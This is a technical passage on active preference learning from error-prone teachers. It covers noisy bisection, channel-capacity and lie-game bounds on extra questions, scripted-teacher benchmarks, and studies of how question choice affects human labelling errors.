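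The bisection example shows how many queries a learner can waste in this way. After the wrong first answer, all nine remaining questions fall between 0.5 and 1, and w isn't there. If the learner then found out that 10% of the teacher's answers are wrong, it could use Bayes' rule to infer from nine straight answers of "below" that the first answer was wrong with 98% probability. But it still wouldn't know where w lies between 0 and 0.5, because it never asked a question there. Beygelzimer and colleagues note the related drawback that data collected with a version space are biased by how the learner collected them, so a different algorithm may not be able to reuse them freely.

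Preference learning also has a problem that ordinary classification lacks, because the controller trained on the reward model produces the next behaviours to compare. If the reward model scores the wrong behaviour highly, the teacher sees more of that behaviour.

In Xie and colleagues' system, for example, the software samples 16 reward models from the version space and plans the robot's movements with their average. It asks the teacher to compare two clips only if at least five of the 16 models disagree with the rest about which is better. Once a hard cut has removed the true reward model, all 16 come from the models that remain. If they all rank a pair the same wrong way, the software skips that pair, even though the teacher's answer would have exposed the mistake. Xie and colleagues do add random noise to half of the robot's plans early in training, which produces some behaviours that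 planning with the reward models alone wouldn't have.

Mistakes carry over differently in APRIL, the algorithm by Akrour and colleagues, because it keeps the preferred trajectory for the next comparison. A wrong answer therefore changes both the reward model and one side of that comparison. The second effect need not last, since a better trajectory can still replace the one wrongly kept.

Later queries can also repair a mistake. The mobility-map researchers observed that a mislabelled example often led their learner, an ensemble of classifiers, to ask about other examples close to it. The labels of those neighbours supply evidence for the right label if the error was random, but they may all be wrong too if it was systematic. Such errors can persist even when several people label each example. Gupta and colleagues took the majority answer of five crowdworkers for each clip in a collection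 of sounds, but for some types of sound 10% of the clips were still mislabelled.

Neighbouring questions can help only if the learner can revise what it inferred from earlier answers. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a version of bisection for unreliable answers, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over w and asks at its median. If this learner assumes a 10% error rate and gets the same wrong first answer, it still assigns a 10% probability to the values below 0.5. Each correct answer that follows multiplies this probability by 1.8, so it rises to 18%, then 32%, then 58%. The learner asks its second, third and fourth questions at 0.72, 0.60 and 0.53, and its fifth at 0.43, back in the half that contains w. Three correct answers are therefore enough to undo the mistake, which nine could not do with hard cuts.

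### Mistakes on near-ties

A wrong first answer produces an average error of 0.25 in the bisection example, but the error in any particular run is roughly the distance from w to 0.5. If w is 0.49 and the teacher answers "above" at 0.5, the estimate ends at 0.5005, about 0.01 from the truth. The wrong answer rules out the true value but keeps values close to it. To this teacher, the two behaviours were nearly equal in quality, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

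A teacher who errs mostly on close calls therefore does much less damage than one who errs at random. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer at t is 1 / (1 + exp(20 · |w − t|)), a Bradley-Terry-type curve. This teacher gets about 7% of first questions wrong, but a wrong first answer causes a mean miss of 0.06, compared with 0.25 for a teacher who errs at random. The teacher will make more mistakes on later questions, as the split points get closer to w, but by then the range is too narrow for a mistake to move the estimate far.

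Errors on near-ties also distort the logistic fit less than errors on obvious comparisons do. A wrong answer pulls the weights with strength p, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is about 0.5 for a near-tie and close to 1 for an obvious comparison. Answers to near-ties also fall almost equally on both sides, so their pulls largely cancel over many queries. When the teacher gets an obvious comparison wrong, few other wrong answers will offset the error.

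### Equal accuracy or equal numbers

The claim that active selection makes mistakes more costly can mean two different things, and only one of them is clearly true.

One way to compare active and random selection is to give each as many answers as it needs to reach the same accuracy when the teacher makes no mistakes. With n random questions, the mean miss is 1 / (2(n + 2)), so random selection needs 2,046 answers to match ten answers from bisection. If the teacher instead answers wrongly 10% of the time, the mean miss with bisection rises to 0.055. The random learner receives about 205 wrong answers, but correct answers surround nearly all of them, and its mean miss stays below 0.001. Teacher error therefore hurts active selection far more in this comparison. But active selection needs only about 1/200 as many answers, so the learner could ask extra questions to protect against mistakes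 and still ask fewer than random selection does.

The other way is to give both learners the same number of answers.

| | No mistakes | One mistake at a random position | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bisecting questions | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ten random questions | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

One mistake makes the mean miss about 200 times larger for bisection and less than twice as large for random selection. Bisection still comes closer to the truth on average, because it is much more accurate when every answer is right. It does worse than random selection only when the mistake is in the first or second answer. These results use hard cuts, which make bisection as vulnerable to mistakes as it can be.

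In a logistic fit, well-chosen queries can make the weights steadier. The effect of a flipped answer shrinks as H grows, and each query adds P(A preferred) · P(B preferred) · x xᵀ to H. The product of the two probabilities is 0.25 when the model gives both answers equal probability, but about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%. Twenty queries with uncertain answers and large differences between the behaviours will therefore make the weights steadier than twenty queries whose answers the model could already predict.

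Experiments on ordinary classification mostly agree. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared random selection with uncertainty sampling, which asks about the examples the current model is least sure of. Uy trained logistic regression models on datasets of tumours, banknotes and telescope readings, giving both methods the same number of labels, up to 120. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling was between 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points more accurate, averaged over the course of learning. Uy then replaced up to 30% of the new labels with wrong ones. The advantage shrank in some conditions, but the average advantage never fell below zero on any dataset.

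Uy also tested whether mistakes on hard examples, the kind an active learner prefers, do more damage than a similar number of mistakes scattered at random. Uy found no reliable sign of this on any dataset, and on the telescope data the scattered mistakes did more damage at two of the noise rates.

This is encouraging, but the conditions favored active selection. Every run began with 20 labels guaranteed to be correct, which rules out the early mistakes that ruin bisection, and logistic regression never eliminates a candidate. The result also depended on the measure of success. On the telescope data with correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two classes, but it was worse than random selection at ranking the examples.

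Even when every label is correct, active selection can do worse than random selection with the same number of labels. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) shows this for choosing the examples closest to the boundary between two classes, and adds that wrong labels would make the failure more severe. This matters for preference learning because a reward model may have far more parameters than there are answers from the teacher.

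Much of the extra harm from a wrong answer therefore comes from the smaller budget and from hard cuts, both of which a designer controls. Using active selection to reduce the budget from 2,000 answers to ten makes each mistake far more harmful. Using it to ask better questions within the same budget may not, provided later answers can still change what the learner inferred from the first few.

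## How many extra questions an error rate demands

A learner can make up for wrong answers by asking more questions, and information theory gives a lower bound on how many it needs. The calculation treats the teacher as a noisy channel. The teacher's true preference is the message, each question is one use of the channel, and an error flips the answer. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) sets out this correspondence for a search along a line. Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, explains that it works in both directions. A strategy for finding an unknown object despite wrong answers is also a code for sending messages over a channel that makes the same errors, as long as the sender can see what arrived.

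### What one answer can carry

A reliable yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, which is enough to halve the candidates. If the teacher errs with probability p, independently each time, an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) measures the learner's uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. For an error rate of 10%,

H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469

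so an answer carries at most 0.531 bits. Singling out one of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits, and 10 / 0.531 is about 19 answers.

| Error rate | Most an answer can carry | Answers for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 5% | 0.714 bits | 14 |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 19 |
| 20% | 0.278 bits | 36 |
| 30% | 0.119 bits | 84 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 344 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |

An error rate of 10% nearly doubles the number of answers needed because the learner doesn't know which ones are wrong. A teacher who says "I can't tell" instead of guessing adds far fewer questions. *Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) gives a capacity of 1 − ε bits per question for a channel that loses a share ε of the answers but never corrupts one. Suppose a teacher is unsure about 20% of the questions. If the teacher guesses, about 10% of all the answers will be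 wrong, and learning ten bits will take 19 questions. If the teacher admits to being unsure, it will take 12 or 13.

The number of answers needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. Near that point, an answer with an error rate of ½ − ε carries about 2.9 × ε² bits, so halving ε quadruples the number of answers needed. At a 45% error rate, getting ten bits takes nearly 1,400 answers.

These figures are minimums. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that a search can come close to them when there are many candidates, but the extra terms in their formula matter when there are few. They give an explicit bound for a related search, in which an answer can also confirm that the learner has found the target. If all n candidates are equally likely and the designer accepts a probability δ of a wrong result, the average number of questions is at most

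(log₂ n + log₂ (1/δ) + 1) / (1 − H(p))

For 1,024 candidates, a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of a wrong result, this comes to 29 questions, compared with the minimum of 19. At a 20% error rate, it comes to 55, compared with a minimum of 36.

### Probabilistic bisection

Probabilistic bisection comes close to this limit. As described in the previous section, it asks at the median and reweights candidates instead of deleting them. Horstein proposed it in 1963 for sending messages over a noisy line. At the median, the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and H(p) bits would remain if it knew the target. The information gain is therefore 1 − H(p) bits, the maximum for any question.

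Jedynak and colleagues prove that always choosing the question with the largest immediate gain is the best plan over any number of questions. Rules that look only one question ahead are normally just rules of thumb. With a 10% error rate, ten questions remove 5.3 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to narrowing the range to 1/40 of its width. Ten reliable answers would narrow it to 1/1,024.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the error rate, that the rate is the same for every question, and that the teacher's errors are independent of one another. Low entropy can also be misleading when there is more than one quantity to learn, because a learner could reach it by estimating the weight of speed very precisely while learning nothing about the weight of smoothness. Jedynak and colleagues had to change their measure in two dimensions to rule this out.

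*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) extends the argument to preference questions. If the learner can construct whatever alternatives it needs and the noise follows a fixed pattern, every question can remove the same amount of entropy, regardless of earlier answers.

A teacher may also err mostly in one direction. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) connects this case to the capacity of an asymmetric channel. Suppose the teacher is always right when the smoother behaviour is better, but wrongly picks it in 20% of the pairs where the faster one is better. The most informative question is then one where the learner gives the faster behaviour a 44% chance of being better, and the answer provides 0.62 bits. A question with even odds provides 0.61 bits, so the learner loses almost no information by ignoring the asymmetry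 when it picks the question.

Assuming the wrong error rate can do much more harm. Let β be the rate the learner assumes. When it asks at the median, a correct answer multiplies the probability of the true value by 2(1 − β), and a wrong one multiplies it by 2β. If the teacher errs 10% of the time, the log probability of the true value rises by an average of 0.53 bits per question with β = 0.1, and by 0.43 bits with β = 0.25. But if the teacher errs 20% of the time and the learner assumes 1%, it falls by an average of 0.34 bits per question, so extra questions tend to make the true value less probable.

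It is therefore safer to assume too many errors than too few. Burnashev and Zigangirov built this caution into their 1974 version of the method. As *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes it, the learner divides the range into small cells, finds the one that contains the median, and asks at a randomly chosen end of that cell. The learner then changes its probabilities less than Bayes' rule would. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved that the chance of a wrong result falls at the best possible rate as the number of questions grows. Much later, *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* proved a comparable rate for Horstein's simpler procedure.

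When the candidates have no natural order, the greedy rule can stall. Nowak points out in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* that once a single candidate holds most of the probability, the learner can nearly predict the answer to every question, so it learns little from any answer. This is a problem if the leading candidate is false. He proposes finding two neighbouring questions for which the candidates, weighted by probability, favour opposite answers, and asking one of them at random.

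Nowak's guarantee for this method grows with log N, as the channel limit does, but it is loose. It requires β to exceed the true error rate. For 1,024 candidates on a line, a 10% error rate and the best β (0.25), the formula guarantees a 95% chance of success after about 95 questions. "Optimal up to a constant" can therefore mean five times the minimum number of questions, which matters to someone who can ask only a few dozen.

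### A fixed number of lies

The channel calculation assumes random errors. An older puzzle is to work out how many questions the learner needs in the worst case, when it knows only how many answers may be wrong. Alfréd Rényi described a version in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam posed another in his 1976 autobiography. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other must find it with yes-or-no questions, but one or two of the answers may be lies.

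A counting argument gives the minimum. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers. If the first player may lie once, each number can produce n + 1 of them, which are the truthful sequence and n others with a single lie. Two numbers must never produce the same sequence, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. So

1,000,000 × (n + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ

With 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side about 16.8 million, so 24 are too few. With 25, the left side is 26 million and the right side about 33.6 million. Pelc proved that 25 questions are enough. His survey gives the values that he and others found for more lies.

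| Lies allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needed | 20 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 36 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 |

With nine or more lies, the questioner needs 3e + 26 questions, where e is the number of lies. The first lie adds five questions, and each lie after the ninth adds three. The result for a single lie still holds if the questioner may ask only whether the unknown number is smaller than some value, which is the kind of question a bisecting learner asks.

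Prior knowledge reduces the number of extra questions each lie requires. *The Entropy of Lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) shows that with at most k lies, the best strategy takes roughly H(μ) + k · H₂(μ) questions on average. H(μ) is the entropy of the learner's initial distribution over the candidates, and H₂(μ) is the average of log₂ log₂ (1/probability). For a million equally likely candidates, H₂(μ) is about 4.3, so each allowed lie adds between four and five questions. Both terms are smaller if the learner starts with a good idea of the answer.

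If the number of lies can grow with the number of questions, the questioner may have no strategy that guarantees success. This happens when a third of all the answers may be lies and there are at least five candidates. If the questioner has to ask everything in one batch, it happens once the share of lies exceeds a quarter, for a large enough set of candidates. A teacher who errs at random 40% of the time only makes the search long, because random errors fall anywhere, while a liar can place lies where they do the most harm. The channel calculation is therefore the better guide for a teacher who slips now and then. The game fits an answerer who sets out to mislead, or a designer who wants a guarantee against the worst possible luck.

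According to the survey, a learner can also prepare its queries in two batches without needing more questions than if it chose them one at a time. This holds for any fixed number of lies, provided the number of candidates is a large enough power of two. The learner asks for each binary digit of the unknown number in the first batch and asks all the checking questions in the second. But it must be free to ask any yes-or-no question, and some of these may not be expressible as a comparison of two behaviours.

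### Asking again or asking something new

The simplest protection is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If the teacher errs independently 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%, at three times the cost. The learner can save some of this by asking a third time only when the first two answers disagree. The error rate is the same, and each question then takes 2.18 answers on average. For ten bisecting questions with hard cuts, a majority of three raises the chance that every cut is right from 35% to 75%.

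Asking a new question each time can yield more information than repeating the same one. Three answers to well-chosen new questions carry up to 1.59 bits, while the majority of three answers to the same question carries 0.82. Repetition is also less efficient in the game with lies. *A Conjecture of Ulam* (2014) considers asking every question of an ordinary binary search twice, so that a disagreement exposes the lie. With a million candidates, this can take 41 questions, compared with 25 for the best strategy.

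Repetition also becomes less efficient as the search gets longer. Every majority has to be right, so a search with more steps needs more repeats at each step. With a 10% error rate, a 95% chance of getting all ten cuts right requires asking each question seven times and taking the majority answer, for 70 answers in all. Nowak's bound on the total number of questions grows like log N × log log N for repetition, whereas the bound for reweighting grows like log N. He conjectures that no method based on repeating questions can avoid the extra factor.

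Repeating a question isn't wasteful in itself, though. The binary search by Dereniowski and colleagues works in stages and asks the same question throughout each stage. It updates its weights after every answer and never rules out candidates outright, and its total number of questions comes close to the channel limit when there are many candidates. Much of the waste comes from repeating a question a fixed number of times, even when the first few answers agree, and from ignoring the size of the majority, since three identical answers are much stronger evidence than two against one.

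### When the same question gets the same wrong answer

All of this assumes that the teacher might answer differently the second time. Repeating a question can't correct a persistent error, and it makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Probabilistic bisection has the same weakness, because its questions get closer and closer to the target. For the machine with 1,000 possible speeds, suppose the teacher has a persistent 10% chance of error on each comparison between neighbours. Only the two comparisons on either side of the favourite separate it from its neighbours. The teacher has a 19% chance of getting at least one of them wrong, and the learner would then rate some other speed at least as likely as the favourite, even after asking all 999 questions. No number of questions can remove this error, but it is usually small because the learner ends up at a speed close to the favourite.

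New questions whose answers overlap with earlier ones can catch errors that repeating a question would miss. Pelc studied the game with lies under a rule that forbids repeating a question or asking its exact opposite. He had in mind faulty test equipment that gives the same wrong reading every time. With one lie and more than three candidates, the questioner needs no more questions than when repetition is allowed, so a million candidates still take 25.

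Jamieson and Nowak have a result of this kind for preferences. Their learner chooses which objects to compare, and when the answers contain no errors, it needs on the order of d log n comparisons to rank n objects in d dimensions, on average. With persistent errors, an error-tolerant version needs on the order of d log² n, a factor of log n more, and its ranking is only probably approximately correct. Random selection needs far more comparisons than this to find an exact ranking, even from a teacher who never errs.

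Both results assume that errors don't spread to related questions. If a teacher can't see the football in one clip, it may also be hidden in the neighbouring clips, and new questions about those clips would then have the same problem.

### What remains of active selection's lead

If the teacher's error rate is constant, a learner that chooses its questions keeps most of its advantage over one that asks random questions. It needs a fixed number of answers for each further bit of accuracy, about two at an error rate of 10%, while the other learner still has to wait for random questions to fall near the target.

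But teachers tend to err more on close calls, and *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* calls the assumption of a fixed error rate "problematic in applications". Its extended method avoids the assumption by running a statistical test at each point it asks about, but then converges only almost as quickly as stochastic approximation, the standard method for finding a root from noisy measurements. Stochastic approximation typically needs 100 times as many measurements for one more decimal place, whereas bisection with a fixed error rate needs only a constant number more.

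The teacher from the previous section shows why. Its chance of a wrong answer is 1 / (1 + exp(20 · |w − t|)), where w is the true value and t is the point where the learner asks.

| Distance from w to t | Error rate | Answers per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 140 |
| 0.001 | 49.5% | 14,000 |

Good questions lie close to w, where the teacher is almost guessing. If the learner knows the shape of this curve, the standard formula for the precision of a logistic fit gives a typical error of about 0.1/√n after n answers at the best point. With questions spread at random over the range, the error is about 0.22/√n, as long as w isn't near either end. Random selection therefore needs about five times as many answers for the same accuracy, whatever that accuracy is. With a teacher who never errs, it needed about 200 times as many to match ten bisecting questions, and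 that ratio grew with the accuracy required. The ratio for the teacher who guesses on near-ties would be higher if the teacher were more decisive, reaching 25 if the 20 in the formula were 100.

Theoretical bounds for preference learning depend on the margin in the same way. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a learner that must correctly predict the preferred answer for every pair in a collection. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the teacher follows a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and that no pair is an exact tie. The number of answers their analysis requires grows with the square of the ratio of a pair's uncertainty to its margin, so halving the smallest margin roughly quadruples the number, all else equal. Their learner therefore concentrates on pairs whose winner is still in doubt. It asks no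 further questions to settle a pair once the preferred answer is known with enough confidence, even if the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, set an easier goal, which is to choose good actions. Their learner asks only when the reward models it still considers plausible disagree about the best action. Over T rounds it asks on the order of

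min(T, d² / Δ²)

questions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d measures how complicated the set of possible preference functions is, and Δ is the smallest margin between the best action and any other, in any situation. They assume that this set contains the teacher's true preference function and that the noise follows a known formula. When Δ is very small, the minimum is T, so the bound no longer promises any saving over asking in every round.

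Many tasks don't require the right answer on every near-tie, and a designer who accepts either behaviour in such a pair can stop asking questions much earlier than expected from these numbers.

The guarantees can also fail because none of the learner's candidates describes the teacher. As a safeguard, Nowak splits the question budget into thirds. The learner fits one model to chosen questions and another to random ones, then spends the last third on questions where the two models disagree and keeps the model that makes fewer mistakes there. On randomly drawn questions, the expected error rate of the model it keeps is at most √(3/n) above that of the better model, where n is the whole budget. That margin is about 3 percentage points with 3,000 questions and 32 points with 30, so the guarantee is of little use on the budgets for which active selection matters most.

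## How the choice of question changes the error rate

A teacher may nearly always be right about some pairs but have to guess on others. The error rate therefore depends partly on which pairs the learner shows, and selection rules based on uncertainty tend to pick the hard ones.

### Near-ties and hopeless pairs

The teacher in the bisection example gives a wrong answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(20 · |w − t|)). Suppose the learner has correctly narrowed w to a range, considers every value in it equally likely, and asks this teacher a question at the midpoint.

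| Width of the remaining range | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 1/2 | 14% |
| 1/4 | 25% |
| 1/8 | 35% |
| 1/16 | 42% |

A learner that asks at random points gets wrong answers about 7% of the time throughout, as long as w isn't near either end. With the same teacher, the bisecting learner gets wrong answers 42% of the time by its fifth question, because its questions get closer to the point where the two behaviours are equally good.

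People show the same pattern. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped pairs of 1.5-second clips from three simulated robot tasks by how much the clips differed in total reward, then labelled them. The larger the difference, the more often the labellers could choose between the clips, and the more often their choice matched the reward.

Pairs from early in training are also hard to judge, because a robot that hasn't learned to stand flails about in both clips and the teacher has little basis for preferring one. Lee and colleagues point out that an untrained controller's behaviour is neither varied nor coherent, so the teacher can't convey much by comparing its attempts. PEBBLE, one of the algorithms they tested, therefore asks nothing at first. It rewards the robot for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first queries show a wider range of behaviour.

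### Six scripted teachers

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, was an early attempt to test learners against several kinds of imperfect teacher. All six of its scripted teachers have access to the true reward.

| Teacher | How it answers | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with more reward | Never |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities (β = 1) | Mostly on near-ties |
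| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but flips 10% of its answers | Equally often on every pair |
| Skip | Answers like Oracle, but discards a pair if both clips score too low | Never |
| Equal | Answers like Oracle, but declares a tie if the clips score about the same | Never |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it | When the end of a clip is unlike the rest |

For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the current controller's average reward over a clip of the same length, so it rises as the controller improves. Even at 0.9, Myopic is short-sighted, giving the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight.

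Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Training on softened labels, which assumes that 10% of answers are random, hardly helped in a test with the Mistake teacher. Both algorithms chose their queries by ensemble disagreement throughout, so the comparison doesn't show whether teacher errors would have done less harm if queries had been chosen at random.

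On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that has to learn to walk, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, even though Oracle always picks the better clip. Equal probably did better because Oracle gives the same answer whether the difference between two clips is small or large. Oracle's answers therefore train the reward model to treat a negligible difference as a preference, whereas Equal's ties train it to give the two clips similar total rewards.

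### More ties, better controllers

Lee and colleagues also used Quadruped to compare ways of choosing queries, with random selection as the baseline. Of the two rules based on uncertainty, one picks the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, and the other picks the pairs to which a single model gives the most even odds. A coverage rule spreads the queries over dissimilar behaviours, and two hybrids combine it with the uncertainty rules.

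The uncertainty rules produced the best controllers. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. With a budget of 2,000 queries and the Equal teacher, the uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model more information, which makes up for the smaller number of clear preferences.

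This is good evidence that a learner can handle many near-ties if the teacher declares them as ties, but much weaker evidence about a teacher who guesses. When the reward model gives both clips even odds, a declared tie leaves it unchanged, because the model already predicts a tie. A guess pulls the weights in a random direction, and these pulls cancel out slowly. The typical net pull of nine guesses is a third of what it would be if they all pulled the same way, and for 900 guesses it is a thirtieth. Guesses may average out over two thousand queries, but not over a few dozen.

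Discarding near-ties also leaves fewer labels for training. Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that skips a pair when the clips' rewards differ by less than half the average reward for a clip of that length, and their software left the skipped pairs out when it trained the reward model. On four tasks, the teacher answered only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by maximum disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% for a baseline called MR. The paper doesn't explain how MR chose its pairs, though random selection is the most likely guess.

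In the main results, the disagreement rule nevertheless produced better controllers than MR, which would match the finding on Quadruped. But this comparison deserves little weight, because the paper gives MR's success rate at turning a dial as 14% in one table and 57% in another, apparently under the same conditions, and the disagreement rule also scored 57%.

### Informative and easy

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. To halve the range, it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues use this example to show that the best question in theory can be impossible to answer. They argue that a learner should weigh what a correct answer would teach it against the person's ability to give one.

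Information gain favors questions that are easy for the teacher without needing a separate term for easiness, because it subtracts the teacher's expected uncertainty from the learner's. In simulations, it led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal and slightly fewer than random selection. The difference from volume removal was clearest in early queries, where mistakes do the most harm to what follows. However, the simulated teachers followed the same choice formula that the learner assumed, so the learner could predict which questions would be hard for them.

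The user study is a better test of that assumption. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm reaching for an object. For each task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question.

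- After each question, people rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had been to choose. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- Volume removal produced more pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart. The difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005).
- At the end of the two simulated tasks, people compared the behaviours learned from the two sets of answers and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

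Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the researchers couldn't count wrong answers. The last result therefore matters most, because it suggests that the easier questions also taught the robot more about what people wanted.

Bıyık and colleagues also let the simulated teachers answer "about equal". Their formula has a parameter, δ, for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

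P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

P(B) is the same as P(A) with the two behaviours swapped. Setting δ to zero removes the third option and gives back the Bradley-Terry formula. With δ = 1, the value they used, the option more than halves the share of wrong answers in these two cases:

| Difference in reward | Wrong, if forced to choose | Wrong, with the option | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
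| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Learning improved in the simulations only partly because there were fewer wrong answers. When the researchers discarded every "about equal" answer, learning slowed in three of the four tasks, so those answers were informative in themselves. The "about equal" option still helped when the learner didn't know δ and had to allow for a range of values.

Maximum regret, the rule by Wilde and colleagues, also produces easy questions, but for a different reason. It selects two paths that would each be a serious mistake if the other were right, and the teacher usually sees a large difference between such paths. The researchers calculated how likely their simulated users were to answer correctly.

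| Task | Maximum regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% |

In the simpler driving task, maximum regret cut the error rate from 16% to 6%, yet the two rules ended up with equally good paths after ten queries, so easier questions don't guarantee a better result. Even with maximum regret, the questions became harder around the fourth, eighth and tenth queries. Wilde and colleagues think that by then the learner was close to the right path and had only similar ones left to compare. They didn't test the rule on people.

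### Pairs that people can tell apart

The rules above use a formula for how people choose to predict which questions will be hard. Two systems from 2025 rely on other signs. *SENIOR* selects pairs of clips in which the robot's motion is visibly different, on the reasoning that people find these easier to compare. Mu and colleagues instead learn from the pairs the teacher declined to judge.

Their software represents each clip as a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points apart if the teacher could rank the clips and together if the teacher skipped the pair. A second training objective groups preferred clips together and rejected clips together. The software then samples new pairs, mainly at distances where the teacher has usually been able to answer, and shows the teacher those for which its reward models' predictions differ most.

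Mu and colleagues compared this with plain maximum disagreement on a simulated walking robot, using human answers. They ran each method three times, with 100 labels per run.

| | Distinguishable pairs favoured | Maximum disagreement only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the labellers could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the reward | 87% | 67% |
| Final score of the controller | 421 | 266 |

The same group of labellers, doing the same task, had an error rate of 13% with one rule and 33% with the other. This is the most direct evidence here that the choice of question changes how often people are wrong, but the experiment was small and the labellers were the researchers, who had an interest in the outcome.

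Questions can also be too easy. When Mu and colleagues always chose the pairs that looked most distinguishable, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% for turning a dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping an object into a target area. They think the chosen pairs were not varied enough. Another risk is that the learner can already predict the answer to a very easy question.

### Moral preferences

Some questions are hard even when the options are very different. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) considers choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. If one patient has waited longer and the other has more dependants, a person can see the difference and still not know which to choose.

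In one study, participants judged kidney cases over ten sessions, with six cases repeated in each session. For some of the repeated cases, participants departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time, and the harder a case seemed, the more their answers varied. Many participants also weighted the patients' features differently from one session to the next.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people with such habits and compared random selection with two active rules over at most 50 questions. One selects the pair that is closest to a tie under the current model. The other is Bayesian and maximises information gain. They scored each method by how well it predicted the simulated person's choices on 1,000 new pairs, averaged over 50 simulated people.

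Both active rules beat random selection until the person's preferences changed. How well they did afterward depended on how many features the person was weighing and how late the change came. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian rule was ahead again within about ten more questions in the mildest case, where the person began to ignore all but the most important feature. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active rules often did no better than random selection for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to learn preferences the person no longer held.

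The learner assumed that people add up weighted features. Some simulated people instead followed if-then rules, combined features in ways the learner didn't allow for, or used information it didn't have. The further they were from the assumed model, the smaller the advantage of active selection over random selection. For simulated people who followed if-then rules based on only a few features, active selection was no better than random and sometimes worse.

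When answers were noisy, the result depended on where the noise came in. In one version, the simulated person valued both options correctly, but a random amount then shifted the difference between the two values. The Bayesian rule still beat random selection, even with a lot of noise, while the rule that asks about the closest pair lost its lead. In the other version, the person's weights themselves varied from question to question, and both active rules did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level.

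The definitions of the two kinds of noise suggest why. Suppose one option is better by 2 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so the person gives the wrong answer 16% of the time. If the learner doubles every difference between the options, the gap grows to 4. With noise of the first kind, the standard deviation is still 2, and the error rate drops to 2%. With noise of the second kind, the standard deviation doubles along with the gap, so the error rate stays at 16%. Increasing the contrast between options makes a question easier only if people's uncertainty doesn't grow with the contrast.

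These results come from simulations, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies with real people. The results still give reason not to treat all inconsistency as guessing between nearly equal options. A person torn between two principles may be just as torn when the stakes on both sides are higher.

### Disagreement and error

Researchers usually measure human error by comparing people's answers with a reward formula. The results vary enormously.

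| Comparisons | Answers that contradict the formula |
|---|---|
| Walking robot, distinguishable pairs favoured | 13% |
| Walking robot, maximum disagreement | 33% |
| Drone flying loops | 39% |
| Robot hand with a pen, first dataset (pen-cloned) | 55% |
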